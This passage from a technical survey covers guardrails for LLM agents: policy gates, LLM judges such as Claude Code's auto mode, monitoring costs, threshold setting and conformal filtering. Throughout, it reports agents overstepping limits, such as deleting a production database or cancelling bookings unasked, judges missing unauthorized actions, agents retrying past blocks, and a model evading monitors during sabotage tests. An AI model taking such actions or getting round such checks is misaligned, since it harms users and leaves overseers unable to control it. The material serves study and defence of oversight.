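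Some policies are harder to classify than her examples suggest. She lists "Remove SSN and names" as a strict policy that pattern matching can enforce. A pattern can match US social security numbers because they have a fixed format, but names have no such format, and a list of names would wrongly flag "Charlotte" when a passenger asks to fly there.

The airline's cancellation rule suits a gate because all four conditions are fields in a database, unlike "be polite" or "stay on the topic of travel." Many rules combine both kinds of condition. For example, τ-bench's airline policy requires the passenger's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. Code can easily check that some message came between the proposal and the change, but deciding whether "fine, I suppose" counts as confirmation requires interpreting what the passenger meant. FORGE lets a rule call a classifier for such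 a condition. The logic around the classifier is then exact, but the verdict is only as reliable as the classifier.

The user's intention can also be missing from the data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to delete all temporary files in a project folder. Whether this is safe depends on how the user works, which a list of forbidden commands can't capture. A rule that the agent may read only files in that folder needs no interpretation.

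### Who writes the rules

In the studies above, researchers wrote most of the rules, usually with access to the test cases. To see what happens in practice, Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fourteen let users write policies, 15 prompt for approval before certain actions, and 16 let users set limits such as permitted folders or network addresses.

The policies are mostly text files in ordinary language, such as the CLAUDE.md file of Anthropic's coding agent. The agent reads the file as part of its prompt and is supposed to follow it, but the file doesn't enforce anything. Formal languages like AgentSpec's would be stricter, but the paper argues that ordinary users cannot write in them. The fixed rules that users set in these products are mainly limits on folder and network access.

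Information-flow rules depend on labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted. None of the 21 products lets users add such labels, although eight of the 59 research papers in the review propose it. Even Tether, which used a single policy for all its tests, needed a list of sensitive files for each task. A company could supply the labels itself, for instance by marking every passenger record as confidential, but it would have to label each source of data and keep the labels up to date.

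Limits also tend to loosen over time. A user tired of approving each action clicks "always allow", and none of the products has a systematic way to tighten the limits again. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang, Li and Tian trace this to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems. Baracaldo blames what is probably the same incident on relying on a prompt. The two explanations are compatible, because the instruction not to change anything was in the prompt and the access settings allowed the deletion.

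## Language models as judges of an agent's actions

Some policies depend on what the user meant, which can't be looked up in a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A fixed rule could forbid all such deletions, but it would also block the ones users ask for.

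The airline has the same problem. Suppose a passenger with an insured ticket writes, "I can't make Friday's flight. What are my options?" and the agent immediately cancels her booking. A gate that checks only the four cancellation conditions allows the cancellation, because insured tickets qualify. But she hasn't agreed to it and may have wanted a later flight. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to give a verdict on the agent's action, can compare her message with the agent's tool call.

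A developer could instead ask the user to approve every action. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them.

### One judgment, step by step

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, an LLM judge replaces most of the user's approvals. Some tool calls skip the judge, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. For every other call, the judge receives three things:

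- **The policy.** This consists of fixed instructions on how to judge, more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and a description of which systems to trust. Users can edit everything except the fixed instructions.
- **The user's messages.**
- **The agent's tool calls,** including the proposed one.

Under its instructions, the judge checks the call against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized. The judge first answers with a single token, for block or allow, and leans toward blocking. If it answers "block", it reads the same input again and reasons in writing before giving the final verdict. If the call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

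In the airline example, the judge would be given the passenger's question and a call to the cancellation tool. The passenger asked about options but did not consent to a cancellation, so the judge should block the call.

The judge does not see the agent's own text. Suppose the agent had written "The passenger has agreed to cancel" just before the call. A judge that read this sentence might believe it. Anthropic removes the agent's text for this reason, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. It also tried other combinations:

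| What the judge sees | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, agent's text and tool results | Worse performance on a test set of real unauthorized actions |
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but the judge blocked actions that users had plainly requested |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |

Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison. It also describes adding the agent's text and the tool results at the same time, so the effect of the agent's justification alone is unknown. Part of the gain may come from the shorter input, which Anthropic thinks is easier for the judge to read.

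Hiding this material deprives the judge of useful evidence. Without tool results, the judge can't tell whether a ticket is insured or whether the agent invented an identifier, so an airline would still need its gate and a check on where arguments come from. The agent's text can also contain evidence against it, as when Qwen3-235B wrote that it was cancelling a booking "as a goodwill gesture". Anthropic considers separate monitoring of a model's written reasoning a complement to this kind of judge.

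### Judges with more structure

A plain prompted judge reads everything and returns a verdict in one pass. If it overlooks a condition, nothing outside the model catches the mistake. Two research systems divide the work differently.

According to *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), GuardAgent (2024) translates a written request into executable checks. For the airline, a model could turn the cancellation policy into code that looks up the booking date, fare class and insurance. That code would act as a deterministic gate, but its reliability would depend on how accurately the model translated the policy.

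*ShieldAgent* (2025) breaks a policy into rules made of predicates, statements that are either true or false. For each action, a language model retrieves similar checks that succeeded before, plans the steps of the new one, and uses tools to decide whether each predicate is true. The airline's rule could be:

may_cancel ⇔ passenger agreed and (booked within 24 hours or airline cancelled or business class or insured)

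For the passenger who only asked about her options, "insured" is true and "passenger agreed" is false, so the rule forbids the cancellation. The airline's staff can see which predicate determined the result and correct it if it was wrong.

In both designs, a language model still has to decide whether the passenger agreed. The model may decide this more reliably when it is the only question, which is why DynaGuard's developers had GPT-4o label one rule at a time.

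### OSGuard: single actions and whole tasks

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested judges both on single actions and on complete tasks. The agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The users' requests are harmless, but the agent may carry them out in dangerous ways.

The first test has 324 proposed actions. The judge receives the user's instruction, a screenshot with a structured description of the screen, and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, and the guardrail blocks unrelated and unsafe actions. Human annotators assigned the correct labels using the same information. The last two columns below are approximate values derived from the precision, recall and F1 that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan report.

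| Judge | Accuracy | Allowed actions blocked | Unrelated or unsafe actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 15% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 30% | 16% |
| DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 9% | 22% |

The best judge looks useful on these figures. The second test used it on 45 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete in their original form. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan kept the instructions but changed each computer's contents so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser also contains other history that the agent should keep. Software checked each computer's final state for both success and damage.

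| Outcome | Without a judge | With the Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed with damage | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The judge changed the outcome of only three tasks. It turned one damaging run into a safe one, stopped another damaging run, and stopped a successful one. With so few changes, the small drop in damage could be due to chance.

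Much of the gap comes from the mix of actions in the first test. Gemini was right about all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, and about 84% of those it had generated itself when asked for a deliberately unsafe plan. On the 58 actions from the altered tasks, it was right only half the time, whereas labeling them all as allowed would have been right 53% of the time. The 79.9% average is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini would judge the cases in the second test.

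These cases are hard because the harmful action looks like progress. Clicking "delete all history" seems to fit a request to clear the YouTube history unless the judge detects the other entries. The agent missed those entries on the same screen, and the judge may miss them for the same reason. The damage can also result from several actions combined, such as selecting too many items and then deleting them, while the judge evaluates only one action at a time.

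Correctly blocking an action also doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task safely. The agent gets the judge's reason and two more attempts at the step, but it has to find a safe way to do it on its own. If it fails, the run ends with the user's task unfinished.

### Showing the judge what a command would do

A judge may need information that neither the user's request nor the proposed action contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "make clean && make", which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes, and in one project that includes the source code.

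Caper runs each command in an isolated container without network access before its language-model judge decides whether to allow it. It records changed files, attempts to connect to the network, and reads of passwords and similar secrets. The judge receives the user's task, the history, the command and a report on these effects, usually about four kilobytes long. If the judge allows the command, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the earlier state. Tether also tests commands before they take effect, but it applies fixed rules to the result, while Caper's judge can consider whether the user asked for that result.

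Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Damage occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins.

The test's design partly explains the large gap. A judge that sees only the request and the command gets the same input for both twins, so apart from random variation it must block both or neither. On SABER, a benchmark that other researchers built with more varied hazards, the gap was smaller, at 6.7% against 14.8% to 21.2%. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's scoring, though they report that Caper also did best under the original scoring. Each system ran each task only once.

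### Error rates that developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on judges in their own products. Anthropic's original figures for auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, are:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unauthorized actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
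| With written reasoning after a "block" | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the cases come from real sessions. There are only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. These are errors of interpretation, which is the task developers use a judge for.

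Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the judge with people. The company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one approval request per session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but the result is still good evidence that routine human approval is a weak check.

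Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The surrounding software supplies this context, so the judge does not have to rely on the agent's account for it.

An outside test had much worse results, according to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Across 128 scenarios, auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorization (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the missed actions, such as file edits, never reach the judge, but the miss rate was still 70% among the unauthorized actions that do. The summary is second-hand, and the scenarios systematically varied the possible damage, so they are not a sample of ordinary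 use. Still, the test suggests that the 17% may not hold for other kinds of requests.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar judge. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. It missed 9.7% of synthetic unauthorized actions. Anthropic's judge missed 17%, but those were real actions, and it did better on synthetic ones, so the two figures don't show which judge is better.

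Codex's judge reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the judge, which denied seven. The judge would not review harmful actions inside the sandbox, such as deleting a file the user wanted to keep.

OpenAI also monitors agents without delaying each action. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, states that the company monitors all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment for misaligned behavior, "with significant compute cost". The overview does not quantify this cost or report the monitor's error rates.

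OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the closest available figure for the compute that monitoring requires. In OpenAI's internal use, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Probes score every token and pass suspicious activity to larger automated investigators, which read the actions and the available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. That may be soon enough to stop a long attack, but not a booking cancellation, which takes effect immediately.

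Unlike the judge in Claude Code, this monitor reads the agent's reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable source of evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being caught, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

### Changes in wording and model

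The two stages of Anthropic's judge use the same model and the same input except for the final instruction, yet their error rates differ widely. The second stage's written reasoning probably accounts for some of this difference, so the difference can't be attributed to the instruction's wording alone.

On OSGuard, a plain prompted judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 48% of unsafe actions as unsafe, while DeAction, a guardrail from an earlier study, labeled only 21% using the same model. DeAction's accuracy was 58% on OSGuard, compared with 84% on the benchmark its developers introduced with it. A judge's published score therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt and test set.

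Replacing the model can matter as much. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing risks and at working out what the user wanted, and ProvenanceGuard's miss rate also depended heavily on the model it used. Persuasive or malicious text in the input can also change a judge's verdict. An airline that uses a judge should keep a set of its own labeled cases and rerun the judge on them whenever the prompt or the model changes, including when a provider updates the model without changing its name.

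## Choosing the threshold at which a check blocks

Many checks return a score instead of a verdict. If a probe scores an answer 0.3, someone has to decide whether that is high enough to block it. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on how common bad cases are.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let p be the probability that an answer or action is a violation, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the case is good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. Allowing is a mistake only if the case is bad, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa, which rearranges to

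p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which a false alarm has a loss of 20 and a miss has a loss of 80. If the probability of a real problem is 0.30, the expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 for intervening and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for doing nothing, so intervening is better. The two expected losses are equal at a probability of 20/(20 + 80) = 0.20, which is the threshold.

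Suppose the airline's agent is about to state a refund rule. If the check blocks a correct answer, an employee has to reply instead, which costs $10. If one in 20 false refund rules leads to a payment of $800, about what Air Canada owed Moffatt, letting a false rule through costs $40 on average. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 40), or 0.20.

Now suppose the agent is about to cancel a seat on a full flight, which the airline can't restore. A false alarm makes the passenger confirm once more, which costs perhaps $2 in delay and annoyance. A wrong cancellation costs $398 for a new ticket. The check should therefore block when the probability of error exceeds 2/(2 + 398), or 0.005, so it should hold back the cancellation even when the cancellation is 99% likely to be right.

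The rule changes slightly if a person reviews every held case, because the review carries the same penalty whether the case is good or bad. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to a human review and 5 to a ticket sent to the wrong team. Review is worthwhile when the probability of an error exceeds 1/5, so the software sends a ticket on automatically only when the classifier's confidence is at least 80%.

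All of this requires p to be a calibrated probability, meaning that about 20% of the answers that score 0.2, for example, are bad. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a threshold computed from costs is unreliable when the scores are overconfident or otherwise poorly calibrated. OpenAI suggests starting at a confidence of 0.7 for its hallucination check. If that confidence were calibrated, 0.7 would minimize expected cost only for an operator to whom a false alarm costs about 2.3 times as much as a miss.

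An operator can avoid the problem by trying many thresholds on labeled cases, adding up the costs at each one and choosing the one with the lowest total. The operator should then measure the total cost at that threshold on other labeled cases, because it may have done best partly by chance. A cascade needs two thresholds, which the operator can choose together in the same way.

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes by giving the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. A single miss may still count for more than a single false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and harmful prompts are rare. If 1% of prompts are harmful, there are 99 harmless prompts for each harmful one, so the tenfold weight implies that one miss is about ten times as bad as one false alarm.

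### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the airline's agent writes 100,000 answers, of which 1% are false. A detector flags 80% of the false answers and 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 800 of the 1,000 false answers and 4,950 of the 99,000 correct ones, so only about 14% of the 5,750 flagged answers are false.

In general, if π is the base rate,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

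The table keeps recall at 80% and changes the other two numbers.

| Base rate | False alarm rate | Answers flagged | Truly false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5,750 | 800 | 14% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 899 | 800 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5,075 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 180 | 80 | 44% |

When 1% of answers are false, reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% makes most flags correct. But an operator usually can't do this just by raising the threshold, because the check also catches fewer false answers at a higher threshold.

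Whether 14% is acceptable depends on how much a false alarm costs and how much a catch saves. At $10 each, the 4,950 false alarms cost the airline $49,500. Catching 800 false refund rules saves $32,000, at $40 each, so the airline would be better off without the check. If the same detector screened 100,000 cancellations, of which 1% were wrong, the false alarms would cost $9,900, at $2 each, and the catches would save $318,400, at $398 each.

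AUROC averages the share of false answers caught over all false alarm rates, including many that no airline would accept, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false alarm rate. For example, imaginary detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.875. Detector A puts 80% of false answers and 5% of correct ones in a high-scoring group, and ranks answers at random within that group and outside it. Detector B scores 75% of false answers above every correct one and ranks the rest at random. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, A catches 16 of the 1,000 false answers and B catches 750.

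The measured error rates of fabricated-citation detectors show the same problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested these detectors on 1,119 references, 54% of which were fabricated or wrong. Such references are far rarer in practice. GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The last column below shows the precision calculated for a base rate of 2%.

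| Detector | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | F1 on the benchmark | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 0.89 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 0.77 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.63 | 16% |
| Rule-based checker, then GPT-5.1 | 97% | 4% | 0.97 | 34% |

Gemini has the lowest F1 of the four, but at a 2% base rate its flags are more likely to be correct than those of either model above it. It misses half of the bad references, so it suits an editor who has little time to check flags and can tolerate misses. Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based checker alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound.

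Some tests of agent monitors report precision at a stated base rate, but that rate may be too high. In *StepShield* (2026), an LLM judge caught 95.4% of rogue trajectories with a 5.6% false alarm rate. At the test set's base rate of 8.1%, about 60% of its alerts were correct, which the paper presents as a realistic figure. If only one trajectory in 1,000 were rogue, less than 2% of the same judge's alerts would be correct.

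*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models can predict an agent's unethical action before it happens. It assumed a base rate of 8% and required a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. No model met both conditions. A model that catches exactly 75% of the bad cases would need a false alarm rate below 3% to reach 70% precision.

### Declining to answer when unsure

A system can also use a threshold to decide when to say that it doesn't know, which is called selective answering or selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. When Obeso and colleagues let a probe interrupt Llama-3.3-70B on difficult factual questions, coverage fell from 76% to 19% and selective risk fell from 72% to 47%.

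To set the threshold, the operator chooses a target, such as at most 10% wrong answers. The operator then uses a labeled calibration set to find the highest risk score at which the system can answer and still meet the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* tested how well this works on new questions, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For targets from 5% to 30%, it measured the average gap between the target and the actual share of wrong answers. The table gives that gap in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The correctness probe is a classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether its answer will be right.

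| Question set | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 19 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 28 | 11 | 22 | 16 |
| MedicalQA (harder medical) | 55 | 41 | 49 | 49 |

These gaps are large enough that a system tuned to be wrong 10% of the time could easily be wrong 20%. For semantic entropy, the main reason is that a model repeats some errors in every sampled answer. Those errors score zero, so beyond some point a stricter threshold no longer lowers the error rate.

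The paper concludes that combining entropy with a correctness probe generally solves this, but its figures only partly support that. For semantic entropy, the best of the entropy methods, adding the probe reduced the gap in five of the 12 combinations of model and question set and increased it in seven. The measured gaps are also imprecise, because each combination had only about 150 calibration and 150 test questions.

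The results again show that AUROC is a poor guide to choosing a detector. On TriviaQA with Gemma-3-4B, semantic entropy and the correctness probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but the gap was 21.5 points for semantic entropy and 7.4 for the probe.

### Removing claims with a conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that, under certain assumptions, gives a guarantee for new cases, which tuning a threshold on past cases does not. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to filter the individual claims in an answer. The operator chooses α, the share of answers that may still contain a false claim after filtering.

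1. **Score.** The model answers n calibration questions. Software splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. **Label.** People mark every claim as true or false. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold above which only true claims remain.
3. **Choose the threshold.** The software sorts the n thresholds and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
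4. **Filter.** At runtime, the software deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and joins the rest into a new answer.

Suppose a calibration answer from the airline's agent contains three claims:

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The refund goes to the original payment method | 0.9 | Yes |
| Passengers can get a refund within seven days | 0.7 | No |
| The airline emails a confirmation | 0.6 | Yes |

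This answer needs a threshold just above 0.7, which also removes the true claim about the email.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the software uses the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new question is like the calibration questions, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90/100 chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest, in which case every claim left after filtering is true.

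The argument assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It holds even if the confidence scores are poor. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration questions, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

The guarantee is an average over similar questions, so answers to some kinds of question can be correct much less often. For example, if 80% of questions are about baggage and the rest are about refunds, 98% of baggage answers but only 58% of refund answers could be correct after filtering, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

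How much useful content the filter removes depends on the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to each question and scored each claim by how many of those answers contained it. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from 25–30% to about 80%, but deleted around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, raising that share by about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims. On mathematics, a similar improvement required deleting about a tenth. Each set had only 50 questions.

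A false claim that appears in every extra answer gets the highest possible score, so the filter can remove it only by deleting every claim. If ten of the 99 calibration answers contain such a claim, the 90th smallest threshold is above the highest possible score, and the filter returns an empty answer to every question. The guarantee still holds, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

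Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict factuality targets lead to many empty or uninformative answers, even when the model has the right reference text. They recommend also reporting how many answers are not empty and how many still contain enough information to answer the question. In their tests, a small entailment model scored claims at least as well as language models that needed over 100 times as much computation.

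Other researchers have tried to preserve more of the answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes uncertain claims less specific instead of deleting them, so "within seven days" might become "for a limited time". In worked solutions, deleting one step can leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples new answers that score highly as a whole and reports that these are more useful than filtered ones, especially when claims depend on each other.

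### When the traffic changes

A threshold can stop working when the mix of questions changes, even if the check stays the same. If a snowstorm raises the share of refund questions in the example above from 20% to 80%, the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 66%.

A change in the base rate also changes the probability that an answer with a given score is false. Suppose 1% of all answers are false, and 20% of the answers with a certain score are false. If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the detector scores true and false answers as it did before, only about 2.4% of the answers with that score are false. An airline that kept blocking them would raise many more false alarms than the cost rule justifies.

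Changing the model can also make a threshold miss its target, just as changing the questions can. When Chen, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to set the threshold for filtering Qwen3-4B's answers, the share of correct answers fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. They chose false claims that the model rated as ones it could have written, so this test is probably harsher than ordinary traffic.

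Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on short prompts. One probe then missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Its false alarm rate on very long harmless prompts was 0%, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks. An airline should therefore set its thresholds again, using newly labeled cases, whenever it changes the model, the policy or the kinds of request that the agent handles.

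### Measuring misses when staff review only flagged cases

Staff who review only flagged answers learn the check's precision but nothing about its misses. They can't infer much about misses from the number of flags either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents in commercial use that handle transactions, where an LLM judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its false alarm rate. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which gave no information about how many defects they contained.

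The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, is

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example of 100,000 answers, the formula gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%, the correct base rate. But if the operator wrongly believed the false alarm rate was 5.5%, the estimate would be only 0.3%. The formula also requires the recall, which the operator is trying to find out.

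The operator therefore has to review some unflagged cases. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for medical records that also works here. Staff review every flagged case and a random sample of the unflagged ones. To estimate the total number of misses, they multiply the misses in the sample by the number of unflagged cases divided by the sample size.

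The airline has 94,250 unflagged answers. If staff review 1,000 and find two false ones, each represents 94.25 answers, so the check missed an estimated 189 false answers. The estimated recall is 800 / (800 + 189), or 81%. With only two misses in the sample, the 95% interval runs from 52% to 94%. A sample of 10,000 with 21 misses would narrow it to between 73% and 86%. Reviewing that many answers is a lot of work, and rarer misses require even larger samples.

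Staff can find more misses by sampling more heavily from answers that scored just below the threshold, then giving each of those answers a smaller weight to offset the heavier sampling. Tang and colleagues found that adjusting the sample to the risk scores narrowed the intervals when misses were concentrated in some risk groups, but helped little when the scores were uninformative. Staff still need to sample some answers with very low scores, because errors that the model repeats consistently can score as low as correct answers.

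The method also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Only about 0.2% of the unflagged answers are false, so reviewers who wrongly marked another 0.2% as false would nearly double the apparent number of misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a similar warning about using language models as reviewers. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss before the airline changes its threshold.

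## What happens after a check blocks

When a check blocks a cancellation, the passenger still needs an answer and the agent's task is unfinished. The software can respond in five main ways.

| Response | In the airline example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The passenger reads a fixed message | She doesn't learn what else she could do |
| Rewrite | Software deletes the false refund rule and sends the rest of the answer | The rest may no longer answer her question |
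| Return a reason | The agent learns which rule it broke and tries something else | It may repeat the call or find another forbidden route |
| Ask a person | An employee approves or rejects the cancellation | The employee may be slow or may approve without looking |
| Stop the task | The conversation ends | Her permitted requests stay undone too |

False alarms are much less disruptive if the agent can try again after a block. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls. If every block ended the session, a session with 200 judged calls would have a 55% chance of ending by mistake (1 − 0.996^200, assuming independent errors). Instead, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that it usually finds one.

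Retries also give the agent more chances to get a forbidden action past a fallible check. If a judge misses 17% of such actions and the agent tries three different versions, at least one gets through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83^3, again assuming independence). The instruction not to work around the block is only a prompt, so the agent may not follow it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. Claude Code therefore stops the agent after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user. A deterministic gate will block the same call every time, but the agent may find a different call that no rule covers.

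### When the check itself breaks down

If a check crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, a system that fails open lets the action through, while one that fails closed blocks it.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built gates that fail open. If a gate's own code raises an error, the software records the error and runs the tool call anyway, so that a faulty gate doesn't block good calls. But if an airline's cancellation gate had such a bug, cancellations would go through without that check, and neither the agent nor the passenger would notice.

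Claude Code has a default that is closer to failing closed. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a session that should start in auto mode starts in manual mode if auto mode isn't available, so the user, rather than the judge, approves actions. This rule applies only when a session starts, and its protection depends on how carefully the user reads the requests.

When a check itself breaks down, an airline should probably fail closed (block the action) on cancellations, because a wrong cancellation does far more harm than a delay, and fail open (let the message through) on politeness. Failing open is risky wherever an attacker can cause the breakdown, for instance by sending a message too long for the check to process.

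### An experiment in which safe success stayed near zero

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how blocking affects whole tasks. They used the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B (about 20 billion parameters) and GLM-4-9B (about 9 billion). They ran each task three times in each configuration, for 2,970 runs in total.

In the baseline, the model's tool calls run unchecked. In the other two versions, the same model also plans each step and acts as a verifier that approves or rejects each proposed action. One verifier has the domain's policy rules in its prompt, and the other has only general instructions. After a rejection, the agent reads the reason and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the software runs the last proposal anyway. This rule had little effect on the results because only 28 runs reached the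 limit.

A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. Sah and colleagues call a success unsafe if the agent changed data before verifying the customer's identity, acted without explicit confirmation, or used made-up data such as an invented customer identifier. All other successes count toward the safe success rate. The table compares the baseline with the policy verifier.

| Model and tasks | Success, baseline | Success, verifier | Safe success, baseline | Safe success, verifier |
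|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

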